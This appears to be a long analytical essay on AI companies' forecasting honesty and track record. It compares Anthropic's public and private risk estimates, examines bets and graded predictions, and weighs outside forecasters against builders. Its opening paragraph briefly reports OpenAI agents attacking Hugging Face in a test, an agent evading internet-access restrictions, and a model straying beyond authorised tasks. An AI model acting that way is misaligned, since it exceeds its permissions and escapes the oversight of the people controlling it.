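In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.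 Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

Delays like these can cost companies a lot of sales, which makes it harder to believe that their warnings are only marketing. But the companies were responding to things that had already happened. OpenAI also had lawsuits and regulators to worry about, and few customers want an agent that ignores its limits. A manager who privately expected progress to stall next year would have made the same decisions.

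Amodei's call to slow down is about the future, but he gave up less by making it. On 12 September he urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The obvious objection is that METR found Anthropic speeding up during the same period. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

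A sincere believer could reasonably take that position. If Anthropic stopped alone, the dangerous technology might arrive almost as soon, in the hands of people Amodei trusts less. But a conditional offer is also attractive to someone who doesn't believe the warning. If the rivals refuse, Anthropic loses nothing, and if they accept, it keeps its place near the front. The offer would be much better evidence of sincerity if the others agreed and Anthropic then had to give up revenue.

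### Public bets

A bet seems to offer a cleaner test, because we can calculate a minimum level of confidence from its odds. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that by the end of 2027 AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book. If Brundage wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. On the money alone, this is a good bet for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than 20/22, or about 91%. He may also have valued the publicity, so his confidence could be lower.

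People also decline bets for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. In 2024 Marcus offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet against Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk didn't accept. A million dollars is trivial to Musk, and taking the bet would mainly have given a critic attention.

Betting on a catastrophe caused by superintelligence is also difficult because the winnings may be worth little if it happens. One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who works outside the companies. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still alive at the start of 2030. But those terms amount to a loan at roughly 5.5% annual interest above inflation, which someone with no fear of AI might also accept. To show a strong belief, the pessimist would have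 to promise to repay far more than an ordinary lender would charge.

### A public estimate and a private one

A more direct way to detect exaggeration is to compare what insiders say in public with what they write in private. The best recent example comes from Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

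According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

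METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR also wrote, "we think it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' other report, on Anthropic's acceleration. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

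Taken literally, Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its private estimate. If the company thought its figure was more likely too high than too low, it presumably put the chance of having passed 2 below 50%. But it could have said "not yet" whether it put that chance at 45% or 2%, and readers need to know which to decide how worried to be.

In this case, Anthropic's private estimate allowed for faster progress than its public wording suggested. If the company were inflating its progress, its private figures should have been lower than its public ones, so this is evidence against deliberate overstatement, at least by the people who prepared the estimate. The difference also fits the incentive to understate how close a current model is to a safety threshold.

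An earlier report, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, had a much smaller problem of the same kind. METR reviewed it and found that its summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no", which could easily be a slip. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but considered the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic chose more impressive figures for investors. According to Mint, its prospectus says that Claude wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures can be true while research is only about twice as fast, since writing code is just one part of research. But the prospectus would give readers a very different impression of the company than the Risk Report would.

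Anthropic shared the private report with METR and could expect METR to comment on it. An estimate that the staff thought no outsider would see would be better evidence of what they believed. The estimate also concerned the present, so it doesn't show whether Clark or Amodei privately expects automated AI research later than he says in public.

Anthropic took a risk by letting METR in when it was about to sell shares, because an outside finding that the claimed speed-up didn't exist would have been extremely embarrassing. It limited the risk by keeping the right to remove confidential material, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development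 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. A company hiding weak evidence could give the same reason, but METR saw the material before Anthropic removed it and could still publish its overall conclusions.

### Messages from the OpenAI lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The case has made public many private messages from OpenAI's early years. In July 2017 OpenAI's leaders sent Musk a forecast that within three years AI would completely solve robotics, prove a long-standing mathematical conjecture and consistently win programming competitions. They also thought that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might have a real chance of producing AGI.

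None of this happened on schedule. If the writers believed their forecast, they were wrong by several years, and anyone who took it as proof of secret knowledge would have been wrong too. But even this private message may not show what they believed, because Musk was OpenAI's main funder and its leaders were trying to persuade him that the project needed far more money.

The lawsuit also produced private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. The notes make motivated reasoning more plausible, but wanting to be rich doesn't show that he doubted what he said about AI. None of the best-known messages shows an OpenAI executive privately giving a much later date for AGI than the public one. The lawyers were looking for promises about the nonprofit, though, so they had little reason to search for forecasts.

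### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. US law makes a company liable to investors for a materially false statement in a prospectus even if nobody meant to deceive them, and the directors may be liable as well. But in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Executives therefore have a strong reason not to put forecasts they disbelieve into a prospectus, but the forecasts they sincerely believe may still be wrong.

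Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This disclosure is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects, because companies can be sued for omitting a risk but rarely for including one, so their lawyers list every risk they can think of. Anthropic listed 88 risks over 93 pages. One is that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Another is that any given training run might fail. Because the list covers progress that is too fast or too slow and gives no probabilities, it is compatible with almost any forecast.

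The plans and factual claims are more informative, because mistakes in them are harder to excuse. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve its successors, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. So the company tells investors much the same thing it tells the public. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the document and tries to sound like a normal company.

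The economic figures are milder too. Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative impact on the world economy will be $22.5 trillion through 2031, and considers it probably too low. That is about 19% of one year's world output, spread over several years, which would be huge for any ordinary technology but small for a country of geniuses. But "probably too low" sets no upper limit, so Amodei could sign the prospectus and privately expect ten times as much.

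### Belief and foresight

Some of these acts are evidence against deliberate overstatement. Kokotajlo and Coxon put their own money at risk, and Anthropic's private estimate was no lower than its public wording implied. Brundage's bet is weaker evidence. But this evidence is only about particular people. An honest researcher and a chief executive who exaggerates can work for the same company, and Kokotajlo's sacrifice doesn't show whether Altman believes his March 2028 date or Wang believes that superintelligence is arriving.

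As in the earlier calculation, these acts would be evidence that the believers are right only if people with accurate forecasts were more willing to take the risk than people with mistaken ones. Good private data could make insiders more confident, but motivated reasoning also makes people more confident. The executives Malmendier and Tate studied were confident enough to put off cashing in large gains, and on average they earned nothing extra by waiting.

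Unlike resigning or making a bet, buying computing power can affect whether the forecast comes true, because hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips might make models improve. If enough investors believe a forecast that is too optimistic, their money may speed up progress, and the forecast could end up nearly right.

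## How have AI builders' past predictions turned out?

A resignation or a bet is evidence of what someone believes. To find out how often such beliefs come true, we need predictions whose deadlines have passed, and AI builders have made these since the 1950s.

### How to grade a prediction

A fair grader starts from the speaker's exact words, because headline writers often change "may" to "will". The prediction needs a deadline and, ideally, a probability. If the speaker gave no probability, the grader has to guess one, using the same rule for friends and opponents.

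The grader also has to decide what would count as success, preferably before anyone knows the result, and ideally has nothing to gain from the verdict. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest restating a vague prediction as one that people could check by observation. They warn against the old debating trick of stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own.

The choice of predictions matters just as much. Suppose a company makes 40 predictions and 30 come true. A critic can list the ten failures, and the company can list ten of its successes. Both lists will be accurate, but readers won't be able to tell from either one that the company was right 75% of the time.

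Some failures are also much worse than others, so it helps to record how late each prediction came true. The table below includes successes and events that happened earlier than predicted, but it isn't a random sample. Several of the predictions are famous because they failed, so the share of failures in the table doesn't measure how accurate builders usually are.

| Who | When | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Still disputed |
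|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late | Little |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong | Nothing |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer | 1970 | A machine will have average human intelligence | 1973–78 | Wrong | Whether he said it |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | A machine will beat top Go players in about ten years | 2024 | 8 years early | Little |
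| Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google | 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, possibly 2026 | True of some scans, not of the job | What "better" covers |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | Wrong | Nothing |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | About a year late at Anthropic | Whose code counts |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" will emerge | Early 2027 | Not yet due, but unlikely | The definition |
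| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | Whether an outsider would agree |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Annual revenue rate of $20–26 billion | End of 2026 | $81 billion by October | Little |

### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. Because they made these four predictions together, they are a fairer sample than a single quotation picked out later. None had come true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 40 years after the prediction.

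Minsky's prediction comes from a *Life* magazine article, and he later said the reporter had misquoted him. A strict grader should probably use his 1967 book instead, where he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. That prediction allowed more time but was also wrong.

In 2017, OpenAI's leaders privately sent Musk a list of predictions. They expected AI to consistently win programming competitions within three years, but it took about eight. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the leading university contest, while the best human team solved 11. Robotics, which was also on the list, is still unsolved.

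Armstrong and Sotala used a much larger sample. Researchers had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters always expect AI just in time to save them from dying, but found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

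Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake.

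Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. People working on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The data were very limited, but they fit the idea that optimists choose to work on the technology.

Most of the 95 predictions in the study must be wrong, because they contradict each other. But the study can't show how often builders are wrong, because human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012. Until it arrives, the only predictions that can be judged are those whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early. Someone who said in 2010 that it was 20 years away may still be right.

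Case studies have a different weakness, which is that a few famous cases can teach a forecaster how predictions go wrong but not how often. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), for example, analysed five well-known predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field.

### Radiologists

In November 2016 Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten years, and those ten years ended last month.

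He had based his advice about jobs on a prediction of what AI would be able to do, and that prediction was partly right. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%, and the screening found 29% more cancers. But radiologists still looked at every scan, and the system did one narrow part of their work.

The advice was bad, since a doctor who started training in 2016 would have finished into a strong job market. Marcus points out that the number of radiologists keeps growing and that some communities don't have enough of them. Besides reading scans, radiologists examine patients, perform procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals may order more scans if reading them becomes cheaper. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about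 the timing but not the direction.

### Self-driving cars

Musk said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service using cars without steering wheels by 2021. Waymo, Google's sister company, announced in 2018 that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, which could provide a million trips a day by 2020. In 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020. According to Marcus, Musk eventually moved that date to 2026, and Marcus expected him to miss the new date as well.

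All of these dates passed without the promised service. Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its own robotaxis two years later. The many people who had concluded by then that the technology would never work were also wrong. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and in February 2026 it said it was providing 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

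Waymo's figure works out at about 57,000 rides a day, or 6% of what it had planned for 2020. Its engineers got a car to drive itself on public roads by then, but they still had to make it safe in one city after another, win over regulators and pay for the fleet. Driverless taxis were running in at least one place by 2020, but a forecast that they would be everywhere by then would have been wrong by many years.

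### Who writes the code?

On 10 March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

If he meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong. Six weeks after he spoke, Google's chief executive said that AI suggestions contributed to well over 30% of the company's new code, and Google is far more enthusiastic about AI than most employers. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the prediction on that reading, and it gave an F.

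In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt interpreted Amodei's prediction generously by counting only Anthropic's code. AI wrote roughly half of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning lines that staff added to a shared code base, though the share was around 90% on a minority of teams. Including scripts that somebody ran once and threw away probably brought the company-wide figure closer to 90% than to 50%. Greenblatt judged the prediction false because he thought most listeners would have had merged code in mind.

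Amodei disagreed, at least at first. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. News reports repeated the first statement. Greenblatt was more worried by Amodei's reluctance to admit that the prediction had failed than by the failure itself. He recommended giving little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks unless something more official backs them up.

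Amodei gave no probability, so Greenblatt estimated one. If "three to six months" means that Amodei's best guess was the midpoint, he was giving his prediction about a 65% chance of coming true within six months and a 35% chance of failing. Greenblatt had predicted that it would fail, and estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. Winning one bit means having given twice the probability to what happened, so Greenblatt would have put the chance of failure somewhat above 70%. It would take several more modest wins like this to show that one of them is the better forecaster.

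Later figures suggest that Amodei foresaw an enormous change when it had barely begun but badly overestimated its speed. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its prospectus put Claude's share of contributions at 90% in September 2026. If the two measures are comparable, Anthropic reached 90% about 18 months after Amodei spoke, three times the longest period he had allowed. Greenblatt's guess of 9 to 15 months was probably a little early too.

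The second half of the prediction can hardly be proved wrong, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen, though many people quoted him without that word. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction a year later, expecting it to look ridiculous, and concluded that his only mistake was oversimplifying.

It is also unclear how much the percentage of code written by AI matters. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader objected that engineers at a good company still have to approve whatever they merge, so he would be surprised if the gain were less than fourfold. A forecast of time saved on a fixed set of tasks would have been far more useful.

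Amodei made a harder prediction at Davos in January 2026, when he said a model "might be 6 to 12 months away" from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*. The article treats this as the old prediction with a new deadline, but the old one was about writing code, which is only part of an engineer's job. The 12 months end next month. Infobae reports that when METR visited Anthropic this autumn, researchers there said AI was mostly helping them and seldom making fully autonomous contributions.

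### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In its March 2025 recommendations to the US government, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei wrote in the essay that such AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, so Anthropic turned the early end of his range into the expected date.

Anthropic listed four properties that powerful AI would have. The first is intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. The evidence that AI has reached this level is strongest in mathematics, where experts are examining the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is weaker in other disciplines, so AI hasn't yet been shown to reach this level in most of them. In his post about METR's assessment that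 ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that Amodei described the results in medicine as early when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

The second property is being able to use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including a mouse, keyboard and web browser. Models can largely do this, though not always reliably. But this condition was easy to meet, because Anthropic had already released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, five months before the forecast.

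Third, the system should work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, like a highly capable employee. Models can now handle tasks that take hours and, according to OpenAI, some that take days. Nobody has shown that they can reliably do work that takes weeks, and in Epoch AI's trial, every model fell short of what the organization expects of an employee.

The last property is the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, chemists described a system based on GPT-4 that planned reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. So models had this property too, at least in a demonstration, before Anthropic wrote it down.

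So the forecast depends almost entirely on Nobel-level ability across disciplines and on weeks of independent work. In November 2025 Greenblatt sketched the path AI would have to follow for Anthropic to be right. By September 2026, AI would be making research engineers about five times as fast and completing most engineering tasks that take a person many months. By December, it would do practically all research engineering without help. METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, which puts the company well behind that schedule.

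Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because established trends pointed to a later date. Those trends implied a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, but METR credited a model with at least that much by the middle of the year. Progress has therefore been somewhat faster than the trends suggested, but much slower than Anthropic's forecast required.

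Anthropic's forecast still has a few months to come true. Greenblatt proposed calling it clearly false if AI obviously can't do this kind of work by the start of July 2027. If Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, as he assumed, one failed forecast wouldn't show that the company was badly calibrated.

Anthropic's leaders now seem to expect a later date. Amodei (2026) wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", or until mid-2027 to mid-2028. Clark gave a 30% chance that AI would do AI research without humans by the end of 2027. If powerful AI must be able to do that research, as Greenblatt thinks, Clark can hardly give the earlier forecast a 50% chance. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, personally estimated the end of 2027 for broadly superhuman AI, according to People Matters' *Anthropic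 researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*.

In the 15 months between March 2025 and June 2026, the expected date for powerful AI moved back by 4 to 16 months. A delay of four months would be a fairly ordinary scheduling error, but a delay of 16 would mean that powerful AI was no closer than when Anthropic made the forecast, as has happened with fusion.

### OpenAI's research intern

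OpenAI says it met the September 2026 deadline for its automated research intern. When Altman set the goal, he said the company might totally fail to meet it. The warning was sensible, but it also meant that OpenAI would lose little if it missed the deadline.

The success is hard to judge because OpenAI assessed its own prediction, and it defined "intern" in the same announcement in which it said it had built one. The definition requires only that "some" of the intern's tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days, so a handful of successes could satisfy it. OpenAI's agents also succeed far more often at some types of work than at others, though human interns are uneven too.

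A better test would give the same tasks to agents and real interns and have supervisors grade the results without knowing who did the work. Until someone runs that test, the fairest verdict is that OpenAI probably met its target on time, in a loose sense. That is a better result than Anthropic's on the 90% claim.

It is weaker evidence about the March 2028 goal, because the automated researcher would also have to choose its own questions. Armstrong and Sotala think people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning progress that comes from hard work and money, but very bad at predicting insight. OpenAI could build the intern mostly through grind, by training agents on more tasks and giving them more computing power, but nobody knows whether that will be enough for the researcher.

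### Builders who predicted too little

In 2014, Coulom's Crazy Stone was one of the best Go programs. When *Wired* asked him how long it would take a machine to beat the top professionals without a handicap, he said maybe ten years, and added that he didn't like making predictions. Less than two years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Coulom knew the existing methods as well as anyone, but insight is hard to predict, and he couldn't foresee how much better those methods would become when DeepMind combined them with deep neural networks.

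Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated AI's progress. Seven years after his remark about radiologists, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He worked at Google for most of that time, so his employer's interests can't easily explain both errors.

Anthropic underestimated its own revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion in the best case. By 31 October 2026 the actual rate was $81 billion, more than three times that best case (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). An error this large probably reflects mostly genuine surprise, although companies have a reason to give investors targets they can beat, and Amodei told an audience at JPMorgan that he wanted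 to "underpromise and overdeliver".

### Have they been better on capability than on impact?

The writer Richard Hanania argues that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have clearly been right. He says this makes it more puzzling that such good AI hasn't led to economic growth and job losses.

Radiology and self-driving cars fit his argument because the machines could do something impressive years before they changed an industry. Altman's prediction about AI agents turned out similarly. In January 2025 he wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents did become useful to programmers in 2025. But in a McKinsey survey that year, only 39% of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit at all, and most of those said it accounted for less than 5% of that profit.

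Productivity data support the same conclusion. The technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported a much larger gain in speed than in the value of their work.

Employment has changed less than the boldest predictions suggested. Economists matched 25,000 Danish workers' chatbot use to their official pay records and found practically no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. But in August 2025, a Stanford study of American payroll data found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The unemployment rate in the United States was still below 5% in early 2026.

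Adoption is the big exception to Hanania's pattern. Anthropic's revenue shows that customers have taken up AI much faster than one of its builders expected, although they could be buying it without yet getting much from it. Builders have also often been wrong about when capabilities would arrive. AI came to write 90% of code later than predicted, and powerful AI will almost certainly be late too. Builders have mostly been right about which abilities would come next. Their worst predictions have been about what would happen to the people who already did the work.

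The comparison also favours capability predictions because a test can settle them within weeks, while impact takes years to show up in official statistics. Some of the boldest impact predictions aren't due yet. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which gives him until 2030. In February 2026 Suleyman told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other professionals within 12 to 18 months.

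Marcus replied that a database of cases in which lawyers were caught using AI-invented material had grown from 112 to 914 in under a year. Lawyers were making more mistakes with AI, but far more of them were probably using it too. Suleyman's deadline falls between February and August 2027, when law firms will be able to say whether he was right.

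## Have outside forecasters and sceptics done better?

The builders' poor record on dates matters to a listener only if someone else has a better one. The obvious candidates are professional forecasters, academic experts, critics of the industry and investors. Most of them gain nothing when progress looks fast, although expert panels include some people from AI companies. These forecasters' predictions should be graded by the same standard as the builders'.

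### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of competition maths problems that his group had built. The forecasters used Hypermind, which pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of MATH. The forecasters' central estimate for 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

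They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They expected a top score of 57.1%, but the best model scored about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely. Scores on a video benchmark rose somewhat faster than they expected, while scores on a test of whether deliberately altered images fool models improved somewhat more slowly.

The MATH result appeared on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked much better if it had come a day later. But a second forecast, which didn't depend on that date, was also too low. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. AI's score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score that year.

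Steinhardt himself had thought the contest's forecasts were aggressive. He suspects the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but nobody collected researchers' predictions in advance.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that they turned out well. The MATH score reached 69.6%, slightly below his central estimate, and the MMLU score was slightly above his central estimate for that benchmark. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year running.

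A participant in Hypermind's contest said he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. He could have beaten everyone else on it. His comment is rare direct evidence of the head start that access to unreleased models gives. Outside forecasts may therefore look slow partly because the best-informed people can't honourably take part.

### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

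In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on threats to humanity, including AI, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded the forecasts on those questions.

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three language-model benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

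Having worked at an AI company did not guarantee a better forecast. In early 2022, a year after leaving OpenAI, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at about 8%, almost the same as the forecasting tournament's experts. Yudkowsky, an outsider, said at least 16%, so both thought it unlikely.

The forecasters who underestimated progress in AI also overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. So a general tendency to expect too little change doesn't explain their errors on AI.

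Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

### The forecasts for 2025

Forecasts in a more recent survey were much more accurate on benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Their forecasts were right about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and about a test of machine-learning research. They were somewhat too high on a software benchmark and too low on computer use and cybersecurity.

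These forecasters weren't typical outsiders. The organisers recruited them through X and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The timing also helped them, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around when the survey opened.

Even this enthusiastic group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised a typical forecast to $19.2 billion at most. The group also greatly overestimated public concern about technology.

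| Forecast | Who made it | Central forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind contest, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | Hypermind contest, 2021 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| AI gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Happened |
| Price of green hydrogen, 2024 | Superforecasters, 2022 | $4.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% |
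| SWE-bench Verified (software), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue rate, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem, 2025 | 2025 survey | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some of the best outside forecasters still underestimate the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. In mid-January 2026 she predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, and by early March her number already looked clearly too low. She also decided that AI had refuted her prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she wrote up the result in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found it more ambiguous than she had assumed.

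### A standing panel of experts

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

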